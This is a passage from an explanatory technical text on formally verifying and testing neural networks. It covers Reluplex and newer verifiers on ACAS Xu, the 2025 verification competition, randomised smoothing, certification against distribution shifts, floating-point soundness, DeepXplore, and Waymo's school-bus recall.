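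Splitting the range at *x* = 0 solves the problem. If 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1, the second neuron is inactive and *y* = ReLU(*x*) ≤ 1. If −1 ≤ *x* ≤ 0, the first neuron is inactive and *y* = ReLU(−*x*) ≤ 1. The two halves cover every allowed input, which proves that *y* ≤ 1.5.

Branch and bound repeats this process automatically:

1. Calculate bounds on the outputs for the whole range of inputs.
2. If the bounds prove the property, that range is finished.
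3. If some input in the range violates the property, stop and report it as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, split the range of an input, or split an undecided neuron into its active and inactive cases. Then repeat the steps for each part.

Better bounds reduce the number of splits. Many current verifiers bound each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For −1 ≤ *x* ≤ 1, the line (*x* + 1)/2 is never below ReLU(*x*), and (1 − *x*)/2 is never below ReLU(−*x*). Their sum is 1, so *y* ≤ 1 follows without splitting. The lines preserve the relation between the two neurons, which fixed ranges lose. In a deep network, the lines still leave some slack at each undecided neuron, and this slack accumulates through the layers, so splitting often remains necessary.

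Reluplex delays splitting in another way. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear conditions, by temporarily allowing a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with the same two-neuron network, asking whether *y* can lie between 0.5 and 1 when *x* lies between 0 and 1.

1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0. Since *y* is too low, it raises *y* to 0.5.
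2. The two ReLU outputs must add up to *y*, so it raises the first one to 0.5.
3. The first neuron's input is still 0, which does not match an output of 0.5, so it raises that input to 0.5 as well.
4. This input equals *x*, so *x* becomes 0.5. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0. All the conditions now hold, and the answer is *x* = 0.5.

Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing it five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough, because the bounds then determined which case applied to each of the others.

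### What Reluplex proved and refuted

The table gives the results for all ten properties. Some apply to most of the 45 networks and others to only one.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| 2. In the same conditions, "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
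| 3. Never "clear" if the intruder is close ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Never "clear" if the intruder is close ahead, flying the same way but more slowly | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| 5. "Strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. "Clear" if the intruder is far enough away | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
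| 7. No strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| 8. "Weak left" or "clear" after "weak left", if vertical separation is large | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. "Strong left" for a nearby intruder, even after "weak right" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. "Clear" for a distant intruder, in a network for a previous "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

For property 3, Reluplex made about 1,240 splits per network on average, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Reluplex also solved all eight of a set of simpler problems, with a four-hour limit on each. The best of five general-purpose solvers solved three, and two of them solved none.

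The counterexample to property 8 is an input for which the network's output contradicts the table. Simulations had already shown signs of this approximation error, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining. The verifier confirmed the error by finding an exact input that produces it.

The 35 counterexamples to property 2 arose because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. After a turn, they can therefore give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, so although the verifier had correctly refuted the property, these networks did not need to satisfy it.

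Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to the inputs could alter one network's advisory. They tested five situations with five values of δ, the most that any input could change. In three situations, the advisory stayed the same for every change up to 0.1, the largest δ they tested. In the other two, they proved that it stayed the same up to 0.025 but found a counterexample at 0.05. Proofs took much longer for larger δ, and in one situation the time rose from 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 to about four hours at δ = 0.1.

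These proofs could be false because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic. It checked the accumulated error, which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. The same problem comes up in the next section.

### Faster verifiers

ACAS Xu has since become a standard test for verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that all seven ranked tools entered the ACAS Xu benchmark. The competition rules limit the total time for each benchmark to six hours, while Reluplex needed 110 hours for property 1 alone. The computers were different, and a time limit does not show how many problems the tools solved, but it indicates the speed the organisers now expect.

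The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs many calculations in parallel on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT, which came second, uses methods from logic solvers, which record why one combination of cases failed so that they can skip others. Third-placed PyRAT can split the inputs for small problems and the neurons for large ones.

The scoring reflects how much worse a false proof is than no proof. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, gets nothing for an undecided problem and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample, which the organisers can check by running the network. The last-placed tool, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches near those that give the most extreme outputs. It can find real violations but cannot prove that there are none.

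*Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a MathWorks worked example for a 2026 software release, shows how to verify these networks and covers all the ACAS Xu properties in the competition.

ACAS Xu suits these methods because each network has only five inputs. Halving the range of every input produces 32 smaller regions to check, whereas doing the same for a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2³⁰⁷². The networks are also small, with about 13,000 weights each, compared with 138 million in the largest image network in the competition. Engineers can define a safe advisory by distances, angles and speeds, but nobody can define pneumonia as a set of pixel values. A successful proof covers every combination of conditions in the range, including the rarest.

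### From a network to a collision avoidance system

A proof may cover only a very small range of inputs. Property 7 is the only one of the ten that covers every distance, direction and speed its network accepts, and Reluplex could not decide it. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the same range by volume. In the situations it covers, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet away, so they would meet in less than a second. A turn of three degrees per second hardly changes a course in that time. The property is a reasonable check that the network does not classify an obvious danger as clear, but it does not show that the network would have avoided the danger earlier.

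The inputs themselves may also be wrong. If a sensor reports an intruder at 5,000 feet when it is at 1,700, the network may respond correctly to the reported distance and still give the wrong advisory. ACAS Xu allows for uncertainty by considering several possible situations, weighting the scores in each by its probability and choosing the advisory with the best weighted total. Even this can undo a property that holds in every one of those situations. Suppose two situations are equally likely and lower scores are better:

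| Advisory | Score in the first situation | Score in the second situation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Turn right | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Clear of conflict | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Property 3 holds in both situations because "clear of conflict" is not the best advisory in either, but that advisory still has the best average score. To rule out this result, a specification must cover the weighted calculation as well as the network. It must also cover the other adjustments the system makes to the scores before it chooses an advisory.

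The table can also be wrong. Julian and colleagues found that their original table too often declared an encounter clear and then advised a turn again, so the developers changed its scores. A network that matched that table perfectly would have reproduced the fault.

### The network in a loop with the aircraft

Each advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the network's next input. Closed-loop verification covers this cycle. The verifier starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, calculates which advisories the network could give, and applies the equations of motion to get the set of states possible one second later. It then repeats these steps from that set. If the calculated set is slightly too large at each step, the excess can grow until the verifier can no longer prove anything.

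Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, tested this on VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with three inputs and 100 hidden neurons. In the test, the aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending towards it. It must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten one-second steps. After an advisory to climb, the model allows several pilot accelerations, so the tools always used either the middle one or the one that brought the aircraft closest to the intruder.

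| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 | Refuted | Refuted |

Two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, obtained all eight results, each in less than half a second. A third, JuliaReach, tested only the middle response and got the same results for it. The results at 22.5 feet per second show that the safety of the same networks can depend on how the pilot responds. Fixing one rule for the response leaves out pilots who respond sometimes strongly and sometimes weakly.

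Larger problems remain difficult. None of the controllers in the competition had more than a thousand neurons, and no tool solved a spacecraft-docking problem. Training a controller to tolerate small changes in its inputs can make it easier to verify. CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify a robot controller trained this way and 412 seconds to verify one trained in the ordinary way.

We can learn little about the VerticalCAS networks from the refutations at the two fastest descents, because no advisory could have prevented these violations. The strongest climb in the model has an acceleration of one third of gravity, or about 10.7 feet per second squared. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descends at 25.5 feet per second and begins this climb immediately. After one second it is 129 − 25.5 + 5.4 = 108.9 feet above the intruder and still descending at 14.8 feet per second. After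 two seconds it is 108.9 − 14.8 + 5.4 = 99.5 feet above, which violates the requirement. With an initial descent of 28.5 feet per second, the separation is even smaller.

The violation also would not be a near mid-air collision, which the competition defines as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The test runs from 25 to 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

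## Proving image classifiers robust to small changes and to modelled shifts

Researchers cannot define a class of pictures by pixel values, so they build the specification for an image classifier around a picture *x* whose correct label *y* they know. They assume that all pictures very close to *x* have the same label. A network gives each class *j* a score *f*_j, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The specification, known as local robustness, is

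if |*x*′_i − *x*_i| ≤ ε for every input value *i*, then *f*_y(*x*′) > *f*_j(*x*′) for every class *j* other than *y*.

If ε is 1/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can stay the same or move by one brightness level in either direction. That allows up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, different pictures. A robustness proof covers all of them, and every value between the brightness levels, so no attack within this limit can succeed on the original picture.

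The proof covers only a small region around one picture, so it does not cover the next picture in the test set or the same scene in fog. A person also has to supply the correct label, because if the network calls a dog a cat, a verifier may still be able to prove that it calls every picture in the region a cat. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and a verifier proves robust.

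### The networks that verifiers can handle

ACAS Xu was one of the easier benchmarks in the 2025 verification competition, which also included much larger image classifiers. The table gives the results Kaulen and colleagues report for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. TinyImageNet is a set of downsized photographs in 200 classes, and VGG-16 is an older convolutional network for full-size photographs.

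| Networks | Weights per network | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Two convolutional networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| One convolutional network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 100% |

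These shares are not certified accuracies, because the organisers accept benchmarks from which the designers have removed many pictures. For the vision transformers, the designers ran PGD with 100 steps from 1,000 starting points and dropped nearly every picture on which an attack could succeed. They also dropped every picture that a basic method with straight-line bounds could prove robust without splitting. From the rest, they chose 100 pictures at random for each network and allowed 100 seconds per picture. For CIFAR-100, they also removed the pictures that were easy to prove robust, but kept some with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, to catch tools that claim false proofs.

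Suppose a transformer labels 600 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, PGD succeeds on 200 of those, and the basic method proves 300. The remaining 100 go into the benchmark. If the verifier proves 62 of them, it has solved 62% of the benchmark, but the certified accuracy is 36% (362 of 1,000 pictures). α,β-CROWN left 75 transformer problems open. A thorough attack had found no error in these, and the verifier found no proof in the time allowed, so nobody knows whether the network is robust there.

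The transformers are the smallest networks in the table and among the hardest to verify. A ReLU consists of two linear pieces, but a transformer also multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and uses smooth functions that have no linear pieces. The designers therefore kept the transformers to two or three layers. They trained both mainly against PGD, and one partly to have narrow interval bounds, which make proofs easier. The two networks classify only 59.8% and 62.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the benchmark uses a radius of 1/255, an eighth of the radius commonly used in research on attacks.

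VGG-16 is about 1,800 times as large, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on it. Some of those problems allowed changes to a single pixel, while others allowed changes to all 150,528 input values. When the allowed region is small enough, interval bounds leave few neurons to split, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. Eighteen problems are too few to show that verifiers can generally handle networks of this size.

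The tools can also be wrong. One benchmark has 50 problems, each with a built-in counterexample that PGD has difficulty finding, so any claimed proof is false. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 but claimed proofs for 12 of the other problems, while CORA found none and claimed 18 proofs. As a long-term goal, Kaulen and colleagues want each tool to output its proof in a form that another program can check.

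### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the search through a network's neurons by building a smoothed classifier *g* from any classifier *f*. To classify a picture, *g* makes noisy copies of the picture by adding independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, then returns the label that *f* gives most often to those copies.

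Let *p*_A be the probability that *f* gives a noisy version the most common label, and *p*_B the probability of the second most common. Then *g* gives the same answer for every picture within a straight-line distance of

*R* = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)),

where Φ is the normal probability function from the discussion of noisy pictures. With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.99 and *p*_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.33 and −2.33, and *R* = 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16.

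The formula comes from asking how much an adversary can change the two probabilities. If the adversary moves the picture by a distance *r*, the cloud of noisy versions moves with it. The two clouds overlap heavily when *r* is small compared with σ, so *f* must give similar answers on both. The worst case for *p*_A is a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, and there

- *p*_A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *r*/σ), and
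- *p*_B rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) + *r*/σ).

In the example, a movement of 0.5 can at worst lower *p*_A from 99% to 91% and raise *p*_B from 1% to 9%. The most common label can change only when the two probabilities meet, which takes a movement of at least 1.16. Ford and colleagues had used nearly the same formula to predict where an ordinary classifier's nearest error lies, but that prediction works only if the classifier's boundary is nearly flat. For the smoothed classifier, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the result holds for a boundary of any shape. However, the guarantee applies only to *g*, not to *f*.

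The guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate *p*_A exactly for a large network. Developers run *f* on a sample of noisy versions and calculate a lower limit for *p*_A that holds with high confidence. If *f* gives the same label to all *n* versions, the lower limit with 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/*n*), and *p*_B can be at most 1 minus this limit. With σ = 0.5, the radius grows slowly with the size of the sample:

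| Noisy versions, all with the same label | Lower limit for *p*_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

For each picture, there is up to a 0.1% chance that the sample was misleading and the stated radius is too large, so 10,000 pictures could produce about ten false certificates. In use, the smoothed classifier also estimates each answer from a sample, which requires many runs of the network. But the method needs no access to the weights and works for any network design, so researchers have applied it to networks far too large for an exact verifier.

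A radius of 1.16 allows a larger change to every value in a small picture than in a large one. In a CIFAR-10 picture, changing all 3,072 values by 5/255 moves the picture by 0.0196 × √3,072 ≈ 1.09, so the certificate covers every attack that changes each value by at most 5/255. In a photograph with 150,528 values, changing every value by one brightness level moves it by 1.52, which is outside the radius. More noise increases the radius for given values of *p*_A and *p*_B, but it also hides detail, so the original classifier makes more mistakes and *p*_A falls.

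### Describing a shift with a generative model

Fog changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so the foggy version of a picture is usually outside both kinds of region above. A region with a much larger radius would include it, but would also include pictures of other things. To verify a classifier against fog, somebody has to describe which pictures count as foggy versions of the original, and no short formula does this.

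Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, learned the description from data. They trained a second network, the generator *G*, on original and altered pictures. It takes a picture *x* and a short list of numbers *z*, and outputs an altered version of *x*. Changing *z* changes the alteration, for instance the amount of fog. Wu and colleagues then connected the generator's output to the classifier's input and verified the two networks as one:

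if ‖*z*‖ ≤ δ, then the classifier gives *G*(*x*, *z*) the label *y*.

Here ‖*z*‖ is the size of *z*, which measures how far the alteration is from the typical one for that picture, and δ is the maximum size allowed. Because only *z* varies, the verifier searches a much smaller space than the space of all pictures.

The generator makes the proof harder in another way. Its last layer turns each number into a pixel value with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10 there are 3,072 of these curves, and unlike a ReLU, a sigmoid cannot be split into a few linear cases. Wu and colleagues handle them by improving the bounds only where necessary:

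1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines and search for a counterexample to this looser problem.
2. If there is none, the property holds for the real network too, because the looser problem allows everything the real one does.
3. If there is one, check it against the real curves. If it satisfies them, the property is false.
4. Otherwise, add a bent line that touches a violated curve and excludes the false counterexample. Then search again.

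For example, the straight lines may allow a sigmoid to output 0.7 for an input of 0, where the true output is 0.5. The added line passes through 0.5 at that point, so the same false counterexample cannot recur. For fog on CIFAR-10, with one pair of networks, the largest δ that Wu and colleagues could prove averaged 0.219 with straight-line bounds alone, 0.273 with branch and bound, and 0.287 with their refinement.

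They then tested ordinary classifiers on the first 100 pictures that each one labelled correctly, with a limit of 20 minutes per picture. The shearing results in the first section come from this experiment. The table shows how many pictures were proved robust against other shifts.

| Pictures | Shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
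| MNIST | Size of the digit | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Developers can use such figures to decide which conditions need more training data, as Wu and colleagues suggest. But comparing rows needs care because each generator has its own scale, so δ = 0.5 may be a slight change for brightness but a large one for rotation.

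Wu and colleagues also compared four training methods on sheared MNIST digits. One of them, invariant risk minimisation, looks for patterns that predict the label equally well under several conditions. Another uses a model of the shift to alter pictures, then adds them to the training data.

| Training | Accuracy, ordinary digits | Accuracy, generated sheared digits | Proved robust, δ = 0.05 | Proved robust, δ = 0.1 |
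|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| With altered pictures | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

The last two columns refer to 500 digits that each classifier had labelled correctly. Training with altered pictures gave by far the best results, but it prepared the classifier for the same shift that the specification describes, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would handle other shifts. Adversarial training helped somewhat even though it doesn't use shearing. Wu and colleagues point out that the second and third classifiers have similar accuracy on sheared digits but very different numbers of proofs at δ = 0.1, and conclude that accuracy is a poor substitute for verification. The difference in proofs may partly reflect how easy the networks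 are to verify, since a digit without a proof may still have no counterexample.

Verifiers have since become better at such problems. The 2025 competition included 72 problems in which a generator of sheared digits is joined to an MNIST classifier. According to Kaulen and colleagues, three tools solved all 72 within the competition's six-hour limit, producing 65 proofs and 7 counterexamples. The combined networks were still small, with 342,000 to 855,000 weights.

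### What the generator leaves out

A proof of this kind covers only the pictures the generator can produce. If the generator has learned only light fog, the classifier can pass verification and still fail in dense fog. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and note that a failed proof helps to improve the generator. The verifier returns a picture that the classifier gets wrong, and a person can see whether it looks like a real foggy street. If it doesn't, the generator needs more training. A successful proof produces no picture to inspect, so Wu and colleagues recommend that people also check the generator's own output.

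According to earlier theory, if the generator is trained well enough, each real altered picture lies, with high probability, within some small distance β of a picture the generator can produce. But the robustness proof covers only the produced picture, so the real one nearby could still be an adversarial example. To rule this out, a verifier would have to prove robustness within β of every picture the generator can produce, which is a harder problem.

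The generator also needs examples of the shift, such as photographs of the same street at different times of day, and these may be expensive to collect. The need for such examples is the main obstacle to verifying a pneumonia detector for a new hospital. Developers would need enough images from that hospital to learn how its scanners, image processing and patients differ from those at the original hospital, and ideally images of the same patients from both hospitals. If they had labelled images from the new hospital, they could also simply test the detector on those.

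Developers do not need to learn a shift from data when physics describes it. Another benchmark in the competition uses indoor pictures from a robot's camera that moves or turns slightly. Its designers calculated each pixel's possible range from a detailed three-dimensional model of the room. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems, 94 of them with proofs. But the movements are tiny. The designers' examples are 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees, far less than a moving robot's camera would shift between two frames.

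### A bound for every small shift

A different approach assumes only that the deployment distribution *Q* is close to the training distribution *P*, whatever kind of change separates them. The Wasserstein distance, *W*₁(*P*, *Q*), measures how close they are. It is the smallest average distance within pairs that can be achieved by pairing inputs from *P* with inputs from *Q*. It is at most 0.05 if every image moves by 0.05, or if 5% of the images move by 1 and the rest stay the same.

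In this part, *R*_P and *R*_Q stand for the expected loss on each distribution instead of the error rate. The bound is

*R*_Q ≤ *R*_P + *L*·*W*₁(*P*, *Q*).

The bound requires two conditions. The relation between input and label must be the same in *P* and *Q*, and moving an input must change its expected loss by at most *L* times the distance moved. By the first condition, each input has the same expected loss under both distributions. By the second, in the best pairing of inputs from *P* and *Q*, the expected loss at each input from *Q* exceeds that at its partner from *P* by at most *L* times the distance between them. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound.

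With *L* = 2 and *W*₁ = 0.05, an expected loss of 0.05 can rise to at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.15. The bound holds for fog, a new camera or an adversary, provided the average change is at most 0.05.

The bound can fail if the labels change. Suppose a hospital starts to count possible pneumonia as pneumonia, as Mount Sinai's labels do. The images stay the same, so *W*₁ is 0 and the bound allows no increase in average loss. If the new rule changes the label of 10% of the images, and the loss on each of these rises from 0.05 to 0.95 while the loss on the others stays at 0.05, the average loss rises from 0.05 to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14. A change in the disease rate usually breaks the same condition, because it changes how likely a given image is to show the disease.

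The bound also fails if the loss rises faster than *L* allows. Suppose every input lies 0.04 from the decision boundary and the loss jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 there. A shift of 0.05 can carry every input across, raising the loss to 0.95 when the bound is 0.15. An ordinary classifier's error on a single input always jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary, so no finite *L* works for its error rate.

A smooth loss has a finite *L*, but that value may be too large to be useful. If each of ten layers can at most triple the distance between two inputs, the whole network can multiply that distance by up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Using this as *L* in the example would give a bound of almost 3,000, though the true loss never exceeds 1. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) object to earlier bounds of this type because *L* becomes extremely large for deep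 networks.

Their solution is to add random noise to each input before classifying it, as in randomised smoothing. The probability of a right answer then changes gradually as the input moves, however abruptly the network itself behaves. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, they prove that the accuracy on two distributions at a Wasserstein distance of at most *w* differs by no more than

ψ(*w*) = erf(*w* / (2√2·σ)),

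where erf, the error function, is closely related to Φ. With σ = 0.5 and *w* = 0.05, the difference is at most 4.0 percentage points, so an accuracy of 90% cannot fall below 86%. For small shifts this amounts to *L* ≈ 0.8, and it holds for any network. Kumar and colleagues need only one noisy version of each test picture, because they certify the average accuracy and not each answer. An adversary may also spread its changes unevenly, with large changes to some pictures and none to others, as long as the average stays within *w*.

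The distance can measure the strength of a transformation, such as a colour shift, instead of the change in pixel values. For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues multiply a picture's red, green and blue values by 2 raised to the powers θ_R, θ_G and θ_B, then rescale the result. They measure the size of a shift by the size of these three numbers and add noise by choosing the numbers at random. If θ_R is 0.1, red becomes about 7% stronger before rescaling, which is a small shift even though it changes many pixels. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy guaranteed for small colour, hue and brightness shifts was often higher than the accuracy they measured for an ordinary classifier under random shifts.

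The condition on labels still applies to this theorem, because Kumar and colleagues set the distance between two examples with different labels to infinity. A changed disease rate therefore makes the Wasserstein distance infinite and the guarantee useless. The distance is also infinite between two pictures if no allowed colour change turns one into the other, so a certificate for colour shifts doesn't cover fog. Developers also need some reason to believe that *W*₁ is small. The bound is most useful before they have collected labelled examples from *Q*, because afterwards they can measure the accuracy directly.

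### Pictures that no verified region contains

Local robustness proofs use pictures that developers already have. Geng and colleagues (2022) object that these proofs therefore guarantee little about the new pictures a deployed classifier receives. A second photograph of the same dog, taken a moment later, will almost certainly differ from the first by more than 8/255 in at least one pixel, which is enough to put it outside the region the proof covers.

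A new picture is very unlikely to lie within ε of a verified one, because it has thousands of values and every one of them must be close. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a new CIFAR-10 picture had a 99% chance of lying within ε of the corresponding value in a verified picture, independently of the others. The chance that all of them did would be 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 in 100 trillion. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the true chance may be much higher, but the example shows how quickly the chance can shrink when every value must be close. Verifying a million training pictures instead of a thousand would hardly help.

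Developers could run the verifier on each new picture. This would show whether a small change could alter the network's answer, but not whether the answer is right, because the picture has no label. It would also be slow, since some CIFAR-100 problems remain unsolved after 100 seconds on a graphics processor. Verifying fresh labelled pictures gives a statistical guarantee, calculated at the end of the section on overfitting, but that guarantee no longer holds after a distribution shift.

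### Proofs about real numbers

A deployed network may violate a proven guarantee even inside the verified region. Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that these are different mathematical objects, so a proof about one need not hold for the other.

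The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ shows why. It equals 1 in real arithmetic, but single precision, a common format for neural networks, stores only about 24 binary digits of each number. The number 2²⁴ + 1 = 16,777,217 needs 25, so with the usual rounding the computer stores 16,777,216 instead, and subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0. If the computer subtracts first, as in 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, the result is 1. Double precision gives 1 in either order, but it has the same problem with 2⁵³ in place of 2²⁴.

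Each neuron adds up many weighted inputs in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how the computer divides the work among processors. The order may also vary between runs. More exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve this problem, because it only describes the real-number network more accurately. The doubt about Reluplex in the previous section instead concerned rounding in the verifier's own calculations.

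Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed network's output if the verifier uses the same number format, rounding and fixed order of additions. If the order is unknown or varies, an interval computed in one order can miss the result of another. A verifier cannot solve this by assuming a plausible worst order, such as adding the largest numbers first, because for some inputs another order gives a lower result. The researchers suspect that finding the true worst order is NP-hard. They found no existing verifier that gives a sound guarantee when the order can vary.

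For most pictures the difference should be too small to matter. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the rounding error of a sum of *n* numbers in single precision, added in any order, to about *n* × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 3,072 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, that is about 0.018. If a proof showed that the correct class's score always exceeds every other score by more than the network's total rounding error, it would also hold for the network in use. A verifier could allow for rounding error in every sum, but the allowances would accumulate through the layers and make fewer properties provable.

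This problem appeared in practice in the 2025 competition, where Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another because of rounding. They had not seen this in earlier years. They scored the tools twice, once accepting only counterexamples that worked exactly on the organisers' computer and once allowing a difference of one millionth. Szász and colleagues expect that practical guarantees will have to assume a specific deployment environment, ideally one that always performs its additions in the same order. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with the same number of decimal or binary places, is another possibility, because its rounding error has a known limit.

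## Driving systems whose failures have no established cause

A proof needs a specification, but developers can search for errors without one. Pei and colleagues wrote a program called DeepXplore to do this. One of the networks they tested steers a car from camera images. Given one picture of a road, it correctly steered left. Given a slightly darker copy, it steered right, which would have sent the car into the guardrail.

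### How DeepXplore finds errors

Testing a network usually requires people to label every test picture. DeepXplore instead compares several networks trained separately on the same task. If one steers left and the others steer right, at least one network is wrong.

Pei and colleagues illustrate the search with two networks that both label a picture of a red car "car". In simplified form, the program changes the picture *x* so as to raise

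*p*₁(*x*) − *p*₂(*x*) + λ·*a*(*x*).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to "car", *a* is the output of a neuron that earlier tests have not activated, and λ is the weight given to *a*. As in PGD, the program follows the gradient in small steps, but it stops when the networks disagree. The picture need not stay within a small radius of the original, but testers can set other limits to keep it realistic, such as allowing only changes in lighting.

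The last term of the sum raises neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Pei and colleagues modelled it on code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. Code coverage is nearly useless for neural networks because, in most of the systems tested, a single random input ran all the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons.

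DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks for driving, recognising photographs and digits, and detecting malicious software. On an ordinary laptop, it found an average of one error per second. Its inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs and 33.2% higher than adversarial examples. Retraining the networks on these inputs improved their accuracy by up to 3%.

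Tests can reach high neuron coverage without being thorough. In the red-nose example from the first section, a picture of a pale nose and a picture of a red car together activate both neurons, so the measure counts both as tested, although no test has combined them. Two pictures could in principle cover all of a network's neurons, but even 20 neurons have about a million combinations of active and inactive. Many corner cases are unusual combinations of ordinary conditions, so tests with high coverage can still miss them. DeepXplore's higher coverage is also weak evidence of better testing, because the program maximises coverage directly. Pei and colleagues warn that high coverage alone may not expose many errors.

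Comparing networks can also miss mistakes. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained on similar data, so the networks may all make the same mistake and show no disagreement.

DeepXplore also does not identify what causes the errors it finds. The network that steered towards the guardrail may have been trained on too few dark pictures, or it may have overfitted the ones in its training set. It may have used brightness as a shortcut, or its decision boundary may pass very close to the picture it got wrong. Retraining on darker pictures could help in all these cases, so an improvement would not show which explanation was right.

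### Waymo's recalls

Real driving systems are harder to diagnose because a neural network is only one part of them. The system must recognise objects, predict what they will do and plan the car's path, and engineers may write some of the rules by hand. Pei and colleagues mention a Google car that hit a bus because its system wrongly predicted that the bus would yield, and a Tesla that hit a white trailer because its system did not recognise it against a bright sky.

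Such a clear distinction is seldom possible in the recalls by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Car makers in the United States report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on a form with a field for the cause. Waymo left this field blank in its filings on school buses, flooded roads and construction zones, although it described what the cars did and partially explained some of the failures.

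In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars because some had illegally passed stopped school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The system has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend. After that, the system sometimes calculated that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and "reasoned that it should proceed".

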